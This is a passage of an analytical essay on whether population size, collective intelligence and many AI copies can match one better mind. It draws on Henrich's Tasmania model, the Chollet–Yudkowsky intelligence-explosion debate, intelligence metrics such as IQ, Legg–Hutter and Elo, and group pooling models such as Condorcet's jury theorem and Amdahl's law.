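People reached Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that rising seas flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived some ten thousand years later, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. Part of the difference seems to be that the Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

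Henrich thinks that isolation left the Tasmanians with too few people to learn from. His model works like this:

1. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one.
2. Most of them do worse than the person they copy. The typical shortfall is α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
3. Their results also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment.
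4. The best of them becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

If N is the number of learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant, about 0.577. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many attempts to choose from, because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε).

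The table applies the formula to two skills, with values of α chosen for illustration.

| Skill | Learners needed to avoid decline | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (α = 5β) | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| Complex (α = 8β) | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |

A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 slows the improvement of the simple skill but makes the complex one decay. Similarly, stone tools in Tasmania became slightly finer while bone tools vanished. Some archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians had no use for much of the missing equipment in their cold, wet climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in an even harsher climate and had bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

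Population enters the formula only as a logarithm, so doubling it adds 0.69β whether there are a hundred learners or a million. Reducing α by one β, so that everyone copies a little more accurately, helps as much as having 2.7 times as many learners. Even in one of the most influential models of the benefits of a large population, then, slightly better learners can make up for a much smaller population.

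### Do larger populations have better tools?

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten groups of Pacific islanders at about the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool each group had and the working parts in each tool. In an example given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Two earlier studies had found no such relationship, but they used populations on continents, where nobody knew how much contact groups had had with each other.

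Ten groups is a small sample, and the largest, Hawaii, had 275,000 people. Laboratory experiments allow more control over who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues compared groups of different sizes, and supporters of Henrich's model cite the result as a "Tasmanian effect" in the laboratory. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment was about maintaining a complex technology rather than making technology more complex. Derex and Boyd reported in 2016 that partly connected groups accumulated more than fully connected ones, probably because separate subgroups try different solutions and can later combine them, while people who can all see each other's work tend to copy the same early success.

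Another experiment found that learning from more people can be a disadvantage. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, successive groups of participants made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier makers. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person learned from one maker, and even then they improved about as much as those of people who practised alone. Participants who saw more planes had better ones available to copy, but they may have had too much to remember, so in Henrich's terms a larger N seems to have come with a larger α.

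Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his reading of the Tasmanian record. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, larger populations had no advantage if everyone copied a parent or did whatever was most common. They also say that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that making one was easy because it only took breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make.

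Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food running short. Only two supported Henrich's prediction. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, led by Mark Collard, a coauthor of the critique. In it, population size accounts for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools across 40 small food-producing societies, and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. Neither study allowed for specialisation. A large society can support full-time carpenters and blacksmiths, so it might have better tools for that reason alone.

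Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the theory is about how many people share information, which may be very different from the census population. They also point out that Henrich had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, then

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

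If p is 0.1, skill changes at a tenth of the speed, but the population needed to avoid decline stays the same. Larger populations lose their advantage only if nobody ever copies the most skilled.

This is a good answer to the simulations, though the formula rests on a generous assumption. If p is zero, skill doesn't change, so Henrich must be assuming that people who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If those copies get worse too, a society that relies mostly on parents will need a much larger population to keep its skills. The point about shared information is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can say a negative result came from measuring population the wrong way. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

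The effect of population size is therefore uncertain, particularly among hunter-gatherers. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, published in 2023, still calls the hypothesis "highly debated" and cites evidence that it may fit food-producing societies better. But both sides accept that people depend on skills they could never have invented on their own, which is the point that matters for the argument about AI.

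### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the isolated mind

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, disputed Good's idea in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal abilities, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had nothing to read and few hard problems to practise on. In his view, if the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over their circumstances, and they don't.

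In Chollet's view, civilisation does most of the problem-solving. It has been improving its own methods for thousands of years through books, computers and scientific institutions, yet he thought progress had been only linear. He judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He expected AI to contribute in the same gradual way.

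Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that we can't learn the limits of intelligence by looking at clever people, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Chimpanzees live in the same world as people and have never built a rocket, but the limits of the smartest chimpanzee don't show that nobody could reach the Moon.

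He also thought that Chollet had misread the evidence about isolated children. Human children have always grown up among other people, so natural selection never favored brains that could develop without them. An engineer might still be able to build such a mind. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, which started with only the rules of Go and became better than any human player after three days of playing against itself. People had taken many centuries to develop the game's strategy.

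Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, but blamed bureaucracy, without much evidence that it was the main cause. He also suspected that researchers' brains were a bottleneck. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because they would still have to wait for their computers.

Chollet's evidence shows that minds depend on culture, but it doesn't show that two minds with the same culture will achieve about the same. One could still get far more out of that culture than the other. The best young mathematicians in a country usually have good schools and books, yet their Olympiad scores still predicted how well their later research would do.

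Chimpanzees can't make up the difference between themselves and humans by growing up in a human culture. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their child, and after years of speech training she could say about four words. Later chimpanzees did better with signs, but none acquired anything like a full human language. So the brain matters a great deal. However, Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans exaggerates the difference between their individual brains, because humans have also had thousands of generations of cumulative culture.

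In Henrich's model, a skill with α = 8β declines by about 0.5β per generation among 1,000 learners. If everyone copied slightly better, so that α fell to 7β, the skill would improve by about 0.5β per generation. After a hundred generations, the two populations would be 100β apart, although their learners differed by only 1β in how well they copied. A modest advantage in learning could account for a huge gap in technology, but only with many learners and many generations. An AI might go through the generations much faster than people, and the two men disagree mostly about how much faster.

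AlphaGo Zero shows how fast learning can be when a program doesn't have to wait for anything outside the computer. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug works may have to wait years. The only part of human culture that AlphaGo Zero did without was the accumulated strategy of Go. Its designers still relied on decades of work in computer science.

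In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he thought simulating a large population of even average people at high speed would accelerate science. He also disputed the claim that scientific progress is linear, because scientists keep using their results to build better tools for research. His position seems more plausible than either extreme, and it doesn't require any single mind to be exceptional.

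### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Chollet that intelligence is collective, but unlike him they expect an explosion. They argue that every earlier explosion was social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language allowed knowledge to accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the whole economy. They see language models as the next step and point to signs of internal debate in models that reason at length. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, so they think the most important task is to design good institutions for these mixed societies.

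Parts of this history are open to dispute. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so some of the growth in intelligence involved improvements in the brain itself, even if social life helped drive them.

A more serious problem is that people have had no practical way to redesign their own brains, so since the invention of writing, any large improvement has had to come from better tools, training or organisation. AI developers can improve the model itself as well as the way its copies work together. Past progress was social when there was hardly any other option, which is weak evidence about which of these will matter more. Evans and colleagues have shown that an intelligence explosion could be social, but not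 that picturing the future as a single powerful system is "almost certainly wrong".

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme accepts that groups can solve problems beyond any individual, but says they also produce stupidity. If these effects roughly cancel out at present, people and AI agents may both be stuck near the current limits of knowledge. He cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well, and warns that AI societies may soon be so unlike human ones that we can learn nothing from comparing them.

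Holme acknowledges that nobody knows whether the two forces balance. Diminishing returns don't show that they do, because each extra scientist could contribute less than the last and still contribute something. The paper-plane experiment better supports his worry, since people did worse with more examples to learn from. His warning about analogies is also fair, though it applies equally to pessimistic analogies.

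### Has a trained model absorbed the culture?

Chollet and Yudkowsky were arguing before modern large language models existed. Developers train these models on an enormous collection of human writing, so they don't begin like AlphaGo Zero or a child alone in the jungle. In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, the models are new ways for people to use what other people know, and it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent individuals.

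Calling a model a cultural technology usefully describes where its knowledge comes from, but not what it can do with that knowledge. Scientists also get almost all their knowledge from other people, and we still distinguish them by how well they use it. A model can be a cultural technology and also, when it runs as an agent, pursue tasks and find new results.

The objection that an isolated brain achieves little is therefore much weaker against these models, because they have absorbed a large part of what such a brain lacks. They haven't absorbed all of it, because people write down only some of what they know. The toolmaker in Tierra del Fuego, for example, probably learned to straighten gnarled wood by watching someone and trying it. Training also captures only what people had written by a certain date, while culture keeps accumulating as people try things, find out which ones work and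 pass them on. Chollet's point about bottlenecks still applies to the first two of these steps.

Muthukrishna calls language models the most powerful tools ever built for reaching the knowledge in the collective brain. (His article also promotes a company he advises.) Critics say that models can only recombine existing ideas, and he replies that people create new ideas by recombination too. His reply is good but incomplete, because most combinations are useless and someone has to find the useful ones. In mathematics a computer can often check a result within minutes, so a model with a good memory and many attempts could make a lot of progress by itself. In medicine or archaeology it would soon need new evidence from outside.

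Copies of a model are exact, unlike a human learner's copy of a skill. This makes α and β both zero in Henrich's formula, so a skill never decays, however few copies there are. But copying never improves the skill either, because the gains came from learners whose results differed from those of the person they copied. Developers who want a population of copies to build up its own culture would have to introduce differences another way, for example by giving the copies different problems, different tools or further training.

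## Is intelligence a quantity that can be added or divided?

A developer who runs a thousand copies of a model can do a thousand times as many calculations as a developer who runs one, and can finish a thousand separate tasks in the time one copy takes to finish one. Whether the thousand copies have a thousand times as much intelligence depends on what kind of quantity intelligence is, if it is a quantity at all.

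### Adding, dividing and ranking

A quantity is extensive if it adds up when we combine things, as mass does, and intensive if it doesn't. If we pour a litre of water at 50°C into another litre at 50°C, we get two litres, still at 50°C. Splitting the water into two equal parts halves the volume but doesn't change the temperature.

Labour looks extensive in this sense, while ability looks intensive. If a company splits its computers equally between two projects, each project gets half as many copies of the model, but every copy can solve the same problems as before. To treat ability as extensive, we would need a way to join two minds so that their joint score always equalled the sum of their separate scores. Lengths can be added like this, because two one-metre rods laid end to end reach two metres, but nobody has found an equivalent way to combine minds. Two people who work together may do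 much better than either would alone, or they may get in each other's way.

We can't even use IQ, the usual measure of intelligence, to say that one person is twice as intelligent as another. The psychologist William Stern calculated the first IQs by dividing a child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. This doesn't work for adults, since a typical sixty-year-old doesn't do twice as well as a typical thirty-year-old. Psychologists now fit raw scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15.

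An IQ of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people. The average of 100 is only a convention, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. If psychologists had set the average at 0 instead, the same two people would score 40 and −30. Two people with IQs of 100 also don't have a combined IQ of 200. On the bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion would score that high, and two average people don't become the equivalent of that person by working together.

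In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences make sense but ratios don't. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense too. Strictly speaking, IQ is ordinal, because test makers decide how far apart the scores are when they fit them to a bell curve. Even a ratio scale wouldn't make intelligence extensive (additive when things are combined). Temperature in kelvins has a true zero, but two objects at 100 K don't reach 200 K when they touch.

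Legg and Hutter (2007) add in *Universal Intelligence* that a relative score like IQ is especially unsuitable for machines, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the comparison population changes whenever the technology improves.

### What the general factor shows

IQ tests combine many kinds of question into one score, and the justification for this goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Spearman noticed that students who did well in one school subject generally did well in the others (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, *High-performing teams*, 2024). He used these correlations to calculate a single general factor, now called g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy.

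Factor analysis, the method he pioneered, looks for one hypothetical score that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all the tests. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first factor's share of the total variance is

share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.3, the share is 37 per cent. With ten unrelated tests it would be 10 per cent.

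A large first factor shows that we can predict someone's results on one test from their results on others, but not that all the tests draw on a single ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern appears if people have many small, independent abilities and each test uses a random selection of them. Any two tests then share some abilities, so their results correlate even though no general ability exists.

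The factor also describes differences between people. If everyone in a population were equally good at every test, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, even if everyone could do calculus. A thousand copies of one AI model are fairly close to this, apart from random variation in their answers. We can't use g to measure how much intelligence the copies have in total, or how much the human species has.

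### Scoring anything that can act

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on comparison with a population. They define the intelligence of an agent as its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts.
- μ is an environment, such as a guessing game or chess. It includes a goal, because it gives out rewards.
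- V(μ,π) is the total reward we would expect the agent to collect in that environment, which can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
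- Σ adds up the results for all the environments.

They chose these weights because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, part of intelligent behaviour. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it was excellent in one fairly complicated environment and useless in almost all others.

The definition places no limits on what happens inside the agent, so we can score a laboratory or a swarm of AI copies as if it were one agent. But we can't work out a group's score from its members' scores alone. Suppose there were only two environments, each with a weight of ½. Agent A earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while agent B does the opposite, so they both score ½. A team of A and B scores 1 if it always lets the right member act, and 0 if it always picks the wrong one. Two copies of A score ½ however they organise themselves.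 Every member of these teams scores ½, so no formula that uses only the members' scores could give all three results. Simple addition also fails because the weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ can't exceed 1, and two agents that score 0.6 can't make a team that scores 1.2.

The measure also has problems when used to score single agents. K cannot be computed exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates Υ by testing agents on randomly generated programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

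The weights are not fully objective, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable language. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can give even a very simple agent a score close to the maximum.

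In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill itself is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training or built-in knowledge. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), summarises this definition as capability per unit of input, with inputs including training data and computation. AlphaGo Zero was a superb Go player, but by Chollet's standard it was a poor learner because it played far more practice games than anyone could in a lifetime.

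Efficiency is a ratio, like a car's miles per gallon, so it doesn't add up either. If ten copies of a program play 100 games each and share everything they learn, they might reach in one day a level that would take a single copy ten days, but they have still used 1,000 games. More copies can therefore make learning faster without making it more efficient.

### Do groups have a general ability of their own?

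*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) describes two studies in which groups of people took something like an IQ test. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing, then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people tried a broader set of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem.

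Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The first factor, which Woolley and colleagues called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent. Across both studies, c correlated only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly (0.26) with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

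The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, so groups' results on one task typically account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in their results on another. With just five tasks, even that correlation gives the first factor 42 per cent of the variance by the formula above. With ten tasks, a 43 per cent share would require an average correlation of about 0.37.

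The study's design may also partly explain the weak link with members' ability. Woolley and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the groups differed less in average ability than individuals do. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of less than 9, so ability has less chance to make a difference. Ability might matter more in a company or a university, where able people often work together.

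*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. Credé and Howardson also suspected that some of the correlation came from groups that made little effort at anything, and from the same individuals taking part in every task. In *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé told the World Economic Forum that a team's performance depends on several things, including leadership and communication, and that one factor can't predict it. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data didn't support the explanation based on effort and members' ability, but they agreed that the tests needed improvement.

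The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported strong support for a general factor, in line with Woolley's view. How well members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill for predicting a group's score, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). However, Woolley was one of the researchers, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out that all 22 studies were the team's own. The analysis left out other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

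Whether a study reproduced the collective intelligence factor seems to have depended a lot on who ran it. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed, some only partly. Bates and Gupta, for example, found positive correlations between all their group tasks, but the average IQ of the members accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They therefore agreed with Woolley that some groups are generally better than others, but disagreed about why.

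Rowe, Hattie and Hester also found that c had a moderate correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, while the correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06. But only five samples had measured IQ, and three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between IQ and group performance at about 0.28. It is therefore too early to conclude that a group's ability has little to do with the ability of its members.

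Researchers also disagree about whether one factor is enough. When Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better, one resembling reasoning ability and the other acquired knowledge. The sample was small, but Woolley, who led the original study, now also favours more than one factor. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalyses the 22 studies and supports a hierarchy of three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

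Some groups probably are better than others across a range of tasks, but independent researchers still need to show that this isn't just because their members are abler. Even if they do, we couldn't use c to work out how to add minds together. It compares a group with other groups that did the same tasks, much as IQ compares a person with other people, so a high score doesn't show that a group can beat its own best member.

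### The same progress on different scales

The choice of scale can also determine whether progress looks gradual or explosive. Ord's example is chess, where every 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, if we ignore draws. The table follows an imaginary program that gains 200 points a year.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating a player rated 2,000 | Chance of winning |
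|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 2,600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially and the chance of winning levels off. All three columns are correct. Ord notes that people who say chess programs have improved only linearly could equally well say "exponentially", because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of the odds.

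A measure can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If we measure a system by how long it works, on average, before making a mistake, this number goes to infinity as the error rate falls to zero, but the system has only become perfectly reliable. Ord gives the same warning about a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or have few original ideas.

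Ord found one result that holds under many changes of scale. If a measure A grows without limit by a certain date, then log(A) does too, so switching to the logarithm doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. It can, however, change whether growth is faster than exponential. The result has limited practical use because hardly anyone expects a real system to reach infinity. Over the finite range that forecasters care about, the shape of the curve depends heavily on the scale. It is better to forecast the date on which a system first does a particular job for less than a particular price, because that date doesn't depend on the scale.

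The Epoch Capabilities Index works in much the same way as Elo. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark (a standard test for AI models) has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The model's predicted score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the available results. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models that have taken both tests.

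Only the difference between C and D affects the prediction, so the index has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5.5's score of 158.2 is 2 per cent higher than Muse Spark's 155.1, but that percentage is meaningless because if Epoch AI had subtracted 150 from every score, GPT-5.5 would be 61 per cent ahead and every prediction would be the same. A steady rise in the index would also look exponential if Epoch AI published the odds of success instead of their logarithm.

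### Can we rank minds at all?

A single index is useful only if different benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order. They mostly do, partly because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham found a dominant general dimension, much like g, and a second one he called "Claudiness". Models that scored highly on it, especially Anthropic's, were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

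Some critics think such differences make the idea of superhuman intelligence meaningless. Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so no system can simply be "smarter than humans". Evans and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity.

There may indeed be no overall ranking, particularly among systems of similar quality. Suppose there are ten independent dimensions of ability and two systems are evenly matched on each. The chance that the first beats the second on all ten is 1 in 1,024. But if the first is so far ahead that it has a 99 per cent chance of winning on each dimension, its chance of winning on all ten is about 90 per cent. If it does win on all ten, we can call it more able without deciding how much each dimension counts.

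A system may not need to be better than people at everything to have power over them. In 2007, researchers in Kyoto reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was better than university students at remembering where numbers had flashed on a screen, although people later did about as well with enough practice. Even if chimpanzees do have better memories of this kind, that advantage gives them no control over what people do to their forests.

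Chalmers reformulated Good's argument so that it doesn't need an overall measure of intelligence. His argument requires only one ability that helps a system create other systems with more of it, and a link between that ability and the others we care about. This answers Kelly's objection in principle, but nobody knows how strong the link would be. An AI system might write code far better than people do, and use that skill to build successors that write it better still, without getting much better at judging which experiments are worth running. How much this would hold it back depends on whether people or other AI systems could supply that judgement.

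## When are many minds worth one better mind?

How many ordinary minds it takes to match one better mind depends mostly on the task's pooling rule, which is how group members' efforts combine into a shared result. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by pooling rule in 1972. Suppose five people would score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 if they each did a task alone. The table shows what they could achieve together, and how that would change if an exact copy of each person joined them.

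| Pooling rule | Example | Five people | With five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all members | Picking apples | 25 | 50 |
| Best member | Solving an equation | 8 | 8 |
| Worst member | Climbing a mountain roped together | 2 | 2 |

One person who would score 10 picks fewer than half as many apples as the group, but beats the group at the other two tasks, with or without the copies.

These figures are upper limits, because groups lose some of their potential through poor coordination and lack of effort. In the 1880s the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that eight men pulling on a rope together exerted only about half the sum of their individual pulls.

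### When one success is enough

Research often follows the best-member rule, since only one person has to find a proof or a new drug. If n people each have an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, at least one of a thousand people succeeds 63 per cent of the time. With p = 0.000001, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, someone with an even chance of solving the problem is as likely to succeed as a group of about 693 people who each have a one in a thousand chance, or about 693,000 people who each have a one in a million chance.

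The formula works only if each member has some chance of success and someone can recognise a correct answer. The first condition can fail even when the average chance of success is above zero. Suppose that everyone has a chance of 0.002 on half of all problems and no chance on the other half. The average chance is still 0.001, but a thousand people now succeed only 43 per cent of the time, and no crowd can do better than 50 per cent. Copies of one AI model may be especially likely to fail on the same problems, because an idea that never occurs to one copy may never occur to the others.

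Recognising the right answer can be as hard as finding it. *Task performance*, a summary of Steiner's scheme, notes that a group matches its best member only if it can tell who that is. Suppose a thousand people each have a 0.001 chance of finding the right answer, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, the checker will accept one right answer and about ten wrong ones. Mathematicians can usually check a proof much more easily than find one, but naturalists failed to see the importance of several early statements of natural selection.

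### Voting and shared mistakes

If nobody can check the answers, the group can vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem, which applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct, where each person votes independently and has the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, 75 per cent in a group of eleven and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. A vote among 101 mediocre judges can therefore be as reliable as one excellent judge. But if p is 0.4, adding people makes the majority less reliable, and in a group of 101 it is right only 2 per cent of the time.

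The theorem depends heavily on independence. Real people read the same books and make the same mistakes, which we can describe with a correlation ρ between their errors. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 everyone makes the same error. When n people with equally variable errors average their estimates, the variance of the result is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n times the variance of one person's estimate. With independent errors it would be 1/n times. The group is therefore worth only this many independent judgements:

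effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about ten. However large the group becomes, it can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for votes, but voting has a similar limit. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time on three-quarters of questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest, where the obvious answer is wrong. Each person is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. A huge crowd will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it will score about 75 per cent, roughly the same as eleven independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Once a group is this large, adding a few people who make different mistakes helps much more than adding thousands who make the same ones.

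### Chains of steps

Many projects fail if any one part fails. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, each worker does one task with quality q, between 0 and 1, and the value of the product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A chain of a hundred steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time when each step is 99 per cent reliable, and 90 per cent of the time when each is 99.9 per cent reliable. Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones at the same task, so a small difference in quality can be worth a great deal.

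His model also implies that the best people should work together. If two people have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5, pairing like with like gives a total of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. This fits Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that a team's success depends more on its weaker members than on its stars.

Checking can make a long chain of steps much more reliable. If someone can spot a failed step and ask another person to redo it, each step follows the best-member rule. Two independent attempts raise the reliability of a step from 99 to 99.99 per cent, so a chain of a hundred such steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Many careless workers can therefore replace one careful worker if their mistakes are easy to see and they don't all make the same ones.

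### Work that has to wait

A group also can't divide work in which each step needs the result of the one before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence for computers in 1967. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence, and n processors divide the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 10 per cent, the job can never go more than ten times faster. The formula for the speedup is the same as the one for the effective number, with s in place of ρ, so one table covers both.

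| Members (n) | Result if ρ or s is 0.1 | Result if ρ or s is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99 |

In research, the sequential share includes any experiment whose result researchers need before they can plan the next one. A faster mind can shorten the planning, which extra people often can't, but it still has to wait for the experiment. Economists usually describe the diminishing returns to extra researchers with a growth model that raises their number to a power λ, called the parallel exponent. In such a model, the returns fall gradually and the total gain has no fixed limit.

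### Can diversity beat ability?

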